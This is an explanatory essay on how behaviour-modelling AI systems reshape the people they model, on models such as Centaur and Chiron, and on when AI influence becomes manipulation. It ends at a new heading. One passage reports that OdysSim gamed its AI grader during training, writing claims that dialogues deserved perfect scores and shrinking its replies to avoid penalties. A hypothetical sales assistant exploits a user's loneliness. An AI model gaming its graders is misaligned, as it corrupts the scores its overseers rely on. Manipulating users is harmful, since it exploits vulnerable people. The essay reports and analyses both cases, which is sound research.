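# How AI Systems That Model People Change Them, and What Their Builders Owe

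## What does it mean for a model to change the people it models?

A behaviour model is an AI system trained or used to predict, measure or simulate what people think, choose or do. A streaming site's recommender is one, since it ranks videos by how likely a viewer is to watch them. So is the part of a navigation app that estimates how many drivers will be on a road at half past eight. A chatbot is also one in a looser sense, because its abilities come from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers can use such models to study human behaviour, and advertisers, campaigners and fraudsters can use the same predictive ability to work out what will influence a person.

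A model can change the people it models because they act on its output. They watch what the recommender puts first, drive where the app sends them and follow the chatbot's advice, and a record of what they did goes into the training of the next version. Part of what builders measure is therefore the effect of their own systems. Builders here are the people and organisations that design, train or release such systems and can change how they behave. Sociologists and philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before recommender systems existed, and their vocabulary is still a good place to start.

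### Forecasts that touch what they forecast

A forecast about people can change the behaviour it predicts. A rain forecast, by contrast, may lead people to take umbrellas but does not affect whether it rains. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasts Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction affects, with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but like any bank it cannot pay out every deposit on the same day. When a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails.

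Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. In his example, the rumour that a bank was insolvent was false until depositors acted on it, but whoever spread it could then cite the bank's failure as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error". The term is now usually used for any prediction that helps to make itself true, whether or not it was false at the start.

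Merton used the bank as a parable, but his real subject was race in the United States, where white trade unionists kept Black workers out of unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were jobless and shut out of the unions took the work that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their opinion. Merton's evidence that the exclusion had led to the strikebreaking was that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. Any prediction that may be producing its own evidence can be tested the same way, by ceasing to act on it and seeing whether the evidence goes away.

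A self-defeating prediction helps to make itself false. If the radio warns that a road will jam at five o'clock, enough listeners may leave early or take the train that the road stays clear. Something similar happened in Los Angeles in July 2011, when a 53-hour closure of the 405 freeway was due. *'Carmageddon' or BBQ—it's up to us* (2011), on county supervisor Zev Yaroslavsky's website, included the mayor's warning of "an absolute nightmare". About 500,000 vehicles would normally use that stretch over a weekend, but according to Time people largely stayed at home and nothing terrible happened. Traffic fell on other roads as well. *Making 'Carmageddon' a Weekend Habit* (Fortin, 2011) cited Los Angeles Times counts showing a drop from 75,000 vehicles to 55,000 on one stretch of the 101 freeway. These counts are consistent with the warning having reduced traffic, but they can't prove it, because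 there was no closure on a comparable weekend without the warning.

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions make it unreliable to judge a forecast by whether it comes true. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) report in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, a review of the philosophical work, that when a model's users act on it, it can be hard to tell whether the model fits because it captured its target well or because it shaped the target. A poor fit may also result from the model's influence. Critics faulted some influential COVID-19 models for being too pessimistic, and some philosophers replied that the pessimistic forecasts had changed people's behaviour and so prevented the predicted outcome.

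Scholars keep rediscovering the idea. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists several later names for it, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Computer scientists have developed a mathematical theory of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts.

### Labels, observers and targets

Classifying people can change them, just as predictions can. In the London Review of Books essay *Making up people*, the philosopher Ian Hacking described what happened after a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, the larger number had become part of the standard set of symptoms, and therapists were drawing out more personalities as a form of treatment. Clinics, conferences and television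 talk shows helped spread the picture of what such a patient was like. Hacking called this the looping effect. People change in response to a classification, so it no longer fits them and its users have to alter it. People can also resist a classification. Homosexuality was once a heavily medical category, and gay pride gave gay people some control over the terms that described them.

Hacking thought that such loops made kinds of people into "moving targets" in general. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues that this conflates changes in people with changes in the classification itself. A diagnosis of depression nearly always changes how the patient feels and acts. For a looping effect, many patients must change in the same way, and by enough that doctors have to revise what "depression" means, which often doesn't happen. Down syndrome, for example, is still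 defined by an extra chromosome however people respond to the label. Tsou's distinction is also useful for AI, because evidence that people respond to a system is much easier to find than evidence that their response then altered the system.

Reactivity is the way people change when someone studies them. For example, an interviewee may give the answer she thinks the researcher wants to hear. Marchionni and her co-authors use the word to cover prophecies and looping effects too, but its older, narrower use is limited to data collection. Even in that narrower use, researchers disagree on the definition. Some count any change caused by people's awareness of being studied, while others count any change the researcher did not intend. Reactivity need not ruin a study. If the treated and comparison groups in an experiment react to the observer in the same way, the reaction cancels out when the researcher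 subtracts one group's result from the other's.

Campbell's law, formulated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more an organisation relies on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to track. In Texarkana, a city on the border of Texas and Arkansas, a school programme paid outside contractors according to how far pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. The original evidence for the law was mostly anecdotes like these, but the police example shows both effects, since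 the crime figures became less accurate and the sentencing became less just.

A school can illustrate all four ideas. A pupil who works harder because an inspector is sitting at the back of the classroom is showing reactivity. If a teacher tells her she will fail, and she despairs and stops studying, the prediction has fulfilled itself. A looping effect occurs when the school labels some children "gifted", the children take up the habits they associate with the word, and the school changes its criteria for giftedness as a result. Campbell's law is at work if lessons turn into drill on past papers because the head teacher's salary depends on exam results. People respond to something different in each case: an observer, a forecast, a label, or a reward tied to a number. A deployed AI system can supply all four at once, because it records and predicts what its users do, sorts them into categories,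 and may also determine who gets an audience or an income.

### The loop in four steps

What machine learning adds to this older list is an automatic return path. Merton's rumour-monger did not go home and retrain on the day's withdrawals. A feedback loop, in the sense that matters for AI, is a cycle in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour in turn changes the system. It has four steps:

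1. Builders train a system on records of what people have done.
2. The system's output reaches people, as a ranking, a route, a score or a reply.
3. People respond, and some of them act differently from how they would have acted without it.
4. Their response enters the data from which builders train or adjust the next version.

The builders of a video recommender train it on logs of who watched what, and for how long, to estimate what each viewer will watch next. A viewer who has finished two chess clips opens the site and finds six more at the top of the page. She watches three, partly because she likes chess and partly because they were there. The log records three views, but not how many chess videos she would have looked for on her own. Unless the builders correct for this, the next version will be trained to treat all three views as evidence of her taste, and her next page will have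 even more chess on it. By then she may like chess more, or she may just have seen less of everything else, and the log looks the same in both cases.

With a chatbot, the path back is less direct. The builders train a model on text that people wrote, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. Someone asks it how to word a difficult letter to a landlord, takes the advice, and perhaps comes away with a new idea of how such letters should sound. The user's response can return as a rating or as further conversation, if the company uses these for training. It can also return as text, when the user publishes something the chatbot wrote or influenced and a later model's builders collect it from the web. A rating reflects a person's reaction, but a later model can also learn from machine-written text posted online that changed nobody's mind.

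In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always shaped people's choices, but argue that AI recommenders differ in degree. Recommenders are present on every large platform, tailor suggestions to the individual, and record each suggestion and choice, and companies can retrain them with little or no human oversight. The paper calls for a new field of study more than it reports results, and it acknowledges how little people outside the companies can observe. Typical data sets show what users chose but not what the system had recommended just before, and outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their recommenders. Without both facts, researchers can observe parts of the feedback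 loop but can't trace the whole loop.

A prediction can also change a person who doesn't know it exists. Merton's depositors heard the rumour and believed it, but the chess viewer sees only the page the recommender produced, not the number it assigned to her. Marchionni and her colleagues recount an old dispute about this difference. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum imagined a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends the missile a correction so that it hits. He thought this followed the same pattern as a prophecy among people. Roger Buck, another philosopher, replied that a person acting on a belief differs from a missile following instructions. Whoever was right about social science, recommenders often work more like Grünbaum's case, because the system acts on its prediction without giving the people concerned a chance to doubt it.

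A feedback loop can also form without any change in people. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Because officers are there, they discover more crime, and their reports feed the next prediction, which sends them back. Residents could behave exactly as before while the system changes which behaviour gets recorded. Someone who looked only at the data could easily mistake this for a change in the behaviour itself.

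### Influence, intention and harm

Arguments about these systems tend to confuse whether a system influences people, whether anyone intended the influence, and whether the influence is harmful. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and a common mistake is to treat evidence about influence as if it settled the question of harm.

A system influences people if they would have acted or thought differently without it. Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* separates "generic" effects, which are any consequences of a scientific claim, from "reflexive" effects, which change the thing the claim is about and so bear on whether the claim is true. If a recommender keeps a viewer up an hour late, it has influenced her, but it affects the accuracy of its own predictions only if it changes what she watches. A builder who looks for influence only in the accuracy figures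 could miss the lost sleep.

A change is intended if somebody was trying to bring it about. The officials in Los Angeles meant to scare drivers off the road, and said so. In 2017, by contrast, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and onto the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. Presumably nobody at the app companies wanted that. Many cases fall in between. The builders of a video site may well intend people to watch for longer, but have no view on whether they end up preferring chess to cookery.

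Whether the influence does harm depends on other conditions, as navigation also shows. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who follow an app's route from zero to 100 per cent. The other drivers chose their own routes with imperfect knowledge of the roads. At full adoption in heavy traffic, cars collectively used 12 to 14 per cent fewer road segments in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome, depending on the app. The researchers assume that each service was choosing a good route for the individual driver, so the crowding was unintended.

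The study's results for carbon dioxide, again in heavy traffic, differed by city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut average emissions per car by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. In Rome, once adoption had passed a threshold, Google Maps raised emissions by up to 2.2 per cent over the level with no app users, and Bing Maps raised them by up to 9.1 per cent. The likely reason is that the apps moved Milan's traffic onto major roads that had been fairly quiet, and Rome's onto roads that were already full. An "eco" setting that weighs fuel use showed much the same pattern as the other services, so considering fuel use on each trip did not guarantee lower emissions across the city. The drivers were simulated, and the routes came from typical traffic conditions, so the drivers' response never altered the next recommendation. The study therefore covers the second and third steps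 of the loop but not the fourth.

On most accounts that Marchionni and her colleagues survey, scientists are responsible for the unintended effects of their claims if they could have foreseen them. Philosophers disagree about how often scientists can foresee these effects. Some think people's reactions are too unpredictable for any individual researcher to anticipate, while others think this excuse is overused.

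## What can science learn from AI models of human behaviour?

Predicting how people will react to a forecast or a ranking requires a model of how people behave. Psychologists have built such models for decades, but most cover a single kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose between risky options, but not how they learn or plan. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build more general models. They take a language model, which has already learned a lot about people from their writing, and train it further on records of what people did in experiments.

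### How a language model becomes a behaviour model

The best-known result is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They first built a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's whole session in plain English, including the instructions and, for each trial in order, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Because every experiment is text, one model can learn from tasks as different as a memory test and a gambling game.

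The next step is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Binz and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. Here only errors in predicting people's choices counted, so that Centaur would learn to predict those choices and not the wording of psychologists' instructions. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, 0.15 per cent of Llama's size, in about five days on one processor.

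The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whom they had held back from training. Given a new person's session up to a certain trial, Centaur assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*, averaged over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model that predicts every choice correctly with certainty scores 0, and one that gives each option in a two-way choice a 50% probability scores 0.69.

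On the held-back participants, Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to giving the real choice a probability of about 64 per cent. The existing cognitive models, each made for its own type of task, scored 0.56, or about 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. Its lead was consistent but not huge, and the comparison put the older models at a slight disadvantage. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, researchers usually fit those models to one person and then predict the same person's later trials, whereas here a single setting of each model had to predict the choices of people it had not been fitted to.

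Binz and colleagues then moved further from the training data, with these scores:

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people only | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

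The model that scored 0.98 did only slightly better than blind guessing among three options, which would score 1.10, but it was using settings carried over from a two-option game. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but was still a weak predictor. Its score of 1.65 means that it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 19 per cent.

Model size matters very little for predicting how new people will behave in familiar experiments. For *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, the largest of them a fifth of Centaur's size. With a big enough add-on, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. But on eighteen experiments from outside the training set, scores varied widely and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen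 beat the best model with no psychological training. Oh and Gobet take the similar scores on familiar experiments as a sign that the models are near a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people are partly unpredictable.

An ordinary chatbot is usually a slightly worse starting point for predicting human behaviour than the raw language model it was built from. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a successor dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They used it to compare raw models with versions that companies had trained further to be helpful, to reason or to handle images. The raw model predicted people better in nearly every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following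 models grew from 0.02 in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. Binz and colleagues tested whether the further-trained models were merely overconfident, with top guesses as good as before, and found that overconfidence alone did not explain the result. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people use. Most earlier studies of simulated participants had used the assistant versions, because they are easier to obtain and to prompt.

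### Chiron and the score of 0.504

How someone chooses between slot machines in a laboratory reveals only so much about them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) presents Chiron, a model that aims to cover personality, attitudes and social behaviour as well. Chiron estimates 109 traits, values and moods, such as conscientiousness or anxiety, from what a person has written or answered. It also predicts how that person will answer further questions, and simulates whole groups of participants in social science experiments.

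Ye and colleagues trained one model, based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, on all three jobs together. The training and test data contain 288,307 records, about 1.4 million answers or choices and nearly 100,000 scores on psychological scales. They come from questionnaires, essays, Reddit posts, blogs and 78 published experiments. Some records are synthetic, because few datasets pair a person's writing with their scores on a psychological test.

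On the measurement task, Chiron's estimates from people's writing correlated with their self-ratings at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the general models. This was the highest correlation in the group, but it is still modest, accounting for about 15 per cent of the variation in self-ratings.

Chiron's headline result is its accuracy at predicting individuals, which was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The test shows a model some of a person's records, often their answers to part of a questionnaire, and asks for the answers that were left out. Accuracy is the share the model gets exactly right, averaged over 29 equally weighted datasets. Because 23 of these are questionnaires or surveys, the score mostly measures how well a model predicts the rest of a person's answers on a form. It does not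 mean that Chiron can predict what someone will do half the time.

Even for that purpose, 0.504 has to be compared with both chance and people's own consistency. Random guessing is right a fifth of the time on a five-point scale and half the time on a yes-or-no item, so an average over mixed formats doesn't show how hard the questions were. People also change their answers. Someone who ticks "agree" today may tick "strongly agree" next month, and we can't expect a model to match a person's answers better than the person does. A score of 0.504 would be excellent if people repeated their answers 60 per cent of the time, but would leave a great deal unexplained if they did so 95 per cent of the time.

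Chiron's lead also varies widely around the average. Its biggest leads came on data such as Reddit posts that someone had labelled for low self-esteem, where it scored 0.88 and the best general model 0.48. That task was to predict the label on a post, which is hardly behaviour. On the four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the prediction training, Chiron averaged 0.391 and GPT-6 Sol 0.370. Its lead over the best general model therefore shrinks from 21 per cent to 6 per cent on unfamiliar questionnaires, and on two of the four it is well within the margin of error. The general models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they may be capable of more. Chiron's results are fairly convincing evidence that training on people's answers helps to predict other people's answers to the same questions, but the evidence that it has learned something about people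 that carries over to new situations is weaker.

### Uses in research

The simplest use is to pilot experiments. Before paying a thousand participants, a psychologist could run twenty versions of an experiment on simulated ones, drop the versions that seem to have no effect, and estimate how many real people the best version needs. Both Centaur's and Chiron's builders propose this. A mistake in the simulation then wastes some effort, since the real experiment still follows. Replacing a survey with simulated answers is riskier because no later study with real people corrects them, and Ye and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate results with human subjects before drawing scientific conclusions.

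A more interesting use is to find out where a theory goes wrong. In their Centaur paper, Binz and colleagues returned to a study in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The original study had compared three strategies: weigh the experts by reliability, count them equally, or follow the most reliable expert who sees a difference. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people count positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this fitted the choices better than the three original strategies did, but Centaur fitted them better still. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, which meant the formula was missing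 something predictable in the choices.

So the researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Reliability evidently mattered even without a tie. When they replaced the either-or rule with a weighted mix of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7, level with Centaur, and psychologists can read and argue with the new formula. It also overturned the earlier comparison, which had favoured the strategy of weighing every expert. A general model like Centaur is useful in such cases because the dataset had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a predictive model from scratch. However, this is a single example, and people still had to notice what the missed choices had in common, which was the crucial step.

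Simulated people can also stand in for customers. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to behave like the human side of a conversation, using 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chat logs, role-play and psychological experiments. Across 23 benchmarks it averaged 64.6, about level with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and came first or tied for first on eight. When it played the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks, it reacted to the AI agent much as people do, scoring 93.2 compared with 93.5 for real users. Developers could use such a model to test how a service handles vague or impatient customers.

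OdysSim's training also shows that such scores can rise without the model improving. For some tasks, another AI model graded the conversations, and OdysSim began inserting claims that the relationship deserved a perfect score into the dialogue. It did this in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of cases until the researchers added a penalty. A different grader deducted points for errors, and OdysSim's replies shrank to phrases like "I'm fine", which contain little to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues caught both problems by monitoring reply length and similar statistics, since both would have looked like progress from the benchmark score alone.

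Other researchers try to simulate particular individuals. Ye and colleagues describe agents that Park and colleagues built in 2024 by giving a language model the transcript of an interview with a real person and having it answer as that person would. A sociologist could then ask the simulated person questions that nobody thought to ask in the interview. However, when Binz and colleagues told models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, in the Psych-201 study, predictions of individual choices barely got better or worse.

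That result counts against the common practice of telling a chatbot to answer as, say, a 35-year-old German woman. It counts less against interviews, which contain reasons, habits and stories that a list of attributes leaves out. In Psych-201 the models could also see the person's earlier choices in the experiment, which may have made the background facts redundant. Still, Ye and colleagues report that general models struggle to work out someone's values even from the person's own statements and often fall back on stereotypes. An agent can sound just like its interviewee and get her next decision wrong, so the test has to be her later answers, measured against how steadily she answers herself. (An accurate portrait would also be useful to anyone wanting to manipulate her.)

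### Prediction without explanation

Centaur drew criticism from cognitive scientists almost at once. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues welcome the dataset but dispute nearly all the conclusions that Centaur's builders drew from it. They argue that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests on the particular effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart, and that it behaves absurdly under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks the basic limits of a human mind. O'Grady (2025), writing for Science, reports that critics found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues also argue that even a model without these faults would not help psychologists understand why people behave as they do.

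The digits illustrate what is missing. Centaur has the full text of the session at every trial, so it doesn't need to remember anything the way a participant must. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for judging what can be concluded about a model's mechanism from its performance, reaches a similar conclusion about a task in which people choose in two stages. Centaur can retrieve the relevant information from its prompt, but it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by thinking ahead, which is one of the processes psychologists designed the task to detect.

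Some critics suspected that Centaur was predicting people's choices by continuing repetitive patterns in them, without using the content of the experiments. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions, removed all the context, or supplied misleading instructions. Any of these changes would confuse a human participant, but Centaur kept most of its accuracy. Oh and Gobet then ran a broader version of the test on eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is full accuracy. Without instructions, the models scored 0.84. When the researchers also blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they got ("some points" in place of a number), the score dropped to −0.12, worse than guessing. So the models do use the content of the experiment, at least on average, but they don't need to be told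 the rules, presumably because they have seen the same games thousands of times in training.

I think the most damaging evidence against a model as a simulator of human behaviour would be that it fails when it isn't given human choices, and Namazova and colleagues found some evidence of this.

 

Predicting the next choice from a person's real history is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Suppose a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time until the odds swap without warning halfway through. A model that always repeats the last choice will predict a real player fairly well, because players mostly repeat themselves. But when the model plays on its own, it never switches machines, even after the odds swap.

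Centaur showed a milder form of this. It predicted choices in the slot-machine task better than a Llama model without the psychological training, but when it played on its own it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it stuck with the losing machine to the end. The "player" here was a standard learning formula rather than a group of people, so the comparison is indirect. In a card-sorting test from outside its training data, where the sorting rule changes without notice, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

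Researchers disagreed about a third task, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play this game on its own and reported that it won about as much as people, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect how often Centaur picked the better machine in the way it does for people. Both findings could be true because they measure different things, and a model can reach a human-like score without making its choices as people do. This matters for rehearsing experiments, which are usually about how people make their choices.

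Binz answers the charge that Centaur merely tracks statistics by citing a study of simple games. People in the study could predict human opponents but struggled with opponents whose moves came from an equation. Centaur had the same trouble, predicting human opponents with 64 per cent accuracy and artificial ones with 35 per cent. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. He may be right, but a model trained only on human behaviour might well predict artificial opponents poorly just because it was never trained on them.

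Oh and Gobet concede more and have a stronger position. They accept that these models don't explain how people make choices, and propose using them to estimate the noise ceiling. If a theory predicts as well as the model, there may be little left to explain. If it does much worse, researchers should examine the choices it fails to predict. In the expert-ratings case, Centaur showed only that a better formula was possible, and the final formula provided the explanation. This answers Bowers and colleagues on whether such models are useful, but the critics so far have the stronger argument on whether Centaur is itself a step towards a theory of the mind.

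### Simulated crowds that agree too much

Simulated people in a group are too alike. When a chatbot plays 200 different employees, most of them give much the same sensible answer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that turns language models into assistants, which rewards the answers most raters like.

Too little variety in simulated answers also makes experimental effects look larger than they are. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a friendlier letter from the boss raises job satisfaction by half a point, and employees' answers typically vary by one point, *d* is 0.5, a moderate effect. If simulated employees show the same half-point rise but their answers vary by only an eighth of a point, *d* is 4, an enormous effect.

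Errors of that size do occur. Across 25 effects from eight studies, the three leading general models' estimates of *d* were off by an average of 1.25 to 3.90. The unadapted Qwen model that Chiron builds on was off by 0.80, and Chiron by 0.22. Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90.5 per cent of comparisons, against 79 to 83 per cent for the others. A general model can therefore give researchers some help in judging which of two messages works better, but they should ignore its estimate of how much better.

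Chiron's caution helps it avoid false findings but also makes it miss real effects. Of 53 comparisons, it correctly found no significant effect in 14, while the other models did so in two to five. But it detected only 20 of the real effects, while they detected 29 to 31. The data it learned variety from is also partly artificial. Scientific papers rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers that language models had generated and edited them until the averages and spreads matched the published figures. The simulated crowd therefore has a realistic overall spread of answers, but the individuals in it may not combine their opinions the way real people do.

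A realistic simulation of an average person doesn't represent everyone either. Psych-101 leans heavily towards participants from rich Western countries, and Zhou and colleagues say the same of OdysSim's data, which also over-represent English-language internet sources. Psych-201 adds studies of children and of other cultures, but models still need to be checked separately for each new group.

Easy simulation may also change what scientists study. Oh and Gobet cite D'Alessandro and Thompson's (2025) worry about a "street light effect", named after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Questionnaires and button-pressing games are easier to turn into text than a quarrel between siblings or the way grief changes someone over two years. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leaves out experiments that don't work in words, and hope to add images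 and other material later. That would help with experiments that nobody has yet put in the right format, but less with things that happen slowly or outside a laboratory. If funders come to expect a simulation first, research on those things is likely to lose out.

### Old data and changing people

The tests so far have tried models on new people, a new task or a new study, but none has tested whether a model can predict behaviour from a later period than its training data. Centaur's unseen participants took part in the same experiments as the people it learned from. Some of Chiron's sources are old, including an essay collection published in 1999 and a blog collection from 2006. Ye and colleagues note that Chiron treats a person's records as a single undated snapshot, so it can't separate a lasting trait from a passing state.

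A model of human behaviour can become outdated as AI systems change how people write and reason. Centaur's participants never saw its predictions, so Centaur did not change them, but they and everyone else are now exposed to recommenders and chatbots. If a model learned from older essays to link orderly prose with conscientiousness, it would rate an untidy student as more conscientious once she started running her essays through an assistant, even though only her software had changed. Similarly, a common mistake on a reasoning puzzle may become rarer if people get used to asking an AI system first or pick up its way of setting out a problem. A model fitted to the earlier answers would still predict the mistake.

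People are again moving targets, in Hacking's sense, and a model's high score on old data doesn't reveal the change. Oh and Gobet's results are a reason for concern, because their models did well on familiar experiments and much worse on new ones, and an old experiment may in effect become a new one if people approach it differently. Researchers could test for this by training a model on data from before a certain date and then repeating the same experiments with new participants every year or two. A worsening fit would show that behaviour had shifted, though not why. Comparing heavy users of AI with otherwise similar people who rarely use it would narrow down the cause, as long as researchers could still recruit enough of the latter.

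## When does modelling people become manipulating them?

Anyone who can predict how people will react can use the prediction to get the reaction they want. A therapist who knows which messages make a patient ashamed can avoid sending them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) points out that a platform with the same knowledge can pick the message that exploits her most effectively. The model is therefore dual-use, and the line between modelling and manipulating depends on what someone does with its predictions.

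Suppose Nora has just moved to a new city and talks to a shopping assistant most evenings. The assistant infers her loneliness from the late hours, the length of her messages and a remark about eating alone. Its sales data indicate that lonely customers are most likely to buy late on Sundays, so it waits until then to offer her a £400 handbag, which it describes truthfully.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what that involves, and they would disagree about Nora's case.

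### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how she decides, in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Nora's case fits well, because she sees a handbag but not the inference about her or the wait for Sunday night. Susser and his coauthors had similar cases in mind. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

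But a lot of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and most people notice when someone is guilt-tripping them. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, since people can allow for an influence once they know about it. But knowing about an influence isn't always enough to resist it. If the assistant told Nora that it was making the offer now because she seemed lonely, she might still buy the bag for the same reason.

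The philosopher Joel Rudinow gave a second account, one of many described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). He held that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. On this view, announcing the timing makes no difference, because the assistant is still using Nora's loneliness. But it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness, since loneliness can give someone a reason to buy or just lower her resistance. If the assistant had offered Nora a place in a local book club, her loneliness would have been a good reason to join, and the timing might have seemed tactful.

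The third account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers the popular idea of subliminal advertising but not Nora's case, since she reads the offer, looks at the price and decides. If it means any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. More recent versions are better. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning while interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. Robert Noggle's early version includes causing an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or drawing too much attention to something that matters little. The question then is whether Nora decides worse on Sunday night than she would at noon on Tuesday. A company could test this by comparing what customers buy at the targeted moment with what they buy at a random one.

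Applied to three versions of the case, the accounts give different answers:

| Version | Hidden influence | Exploiting a weakness | Interfering with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbag, timing hidden | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she would refuse at another hour |
| Handbag, timing announced | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she still decides worse |
| Book club, timing hidden | Arguably manipulation | Probably not | Probably not |

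Most of these definitions also assume that somebody intends to manipulate. But a system trained to maximise sales can learn to target lonely people without anyone at the company deciding that it should, much as assistants can learn manipulation from user ratings. Michael Klenk's account handles such cases better. He thinks a manipulator influences others without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to them. A company that times an offer purely to raise sales fits that description, even if no employee has thought about loneliness.

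Other philosophers doubt that a definition is needed. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. In Nora's case, candidates include the secrecy, the use of her loneliness and the quality of her decision. A builder could investigate any of these without defining manipulation.

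### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

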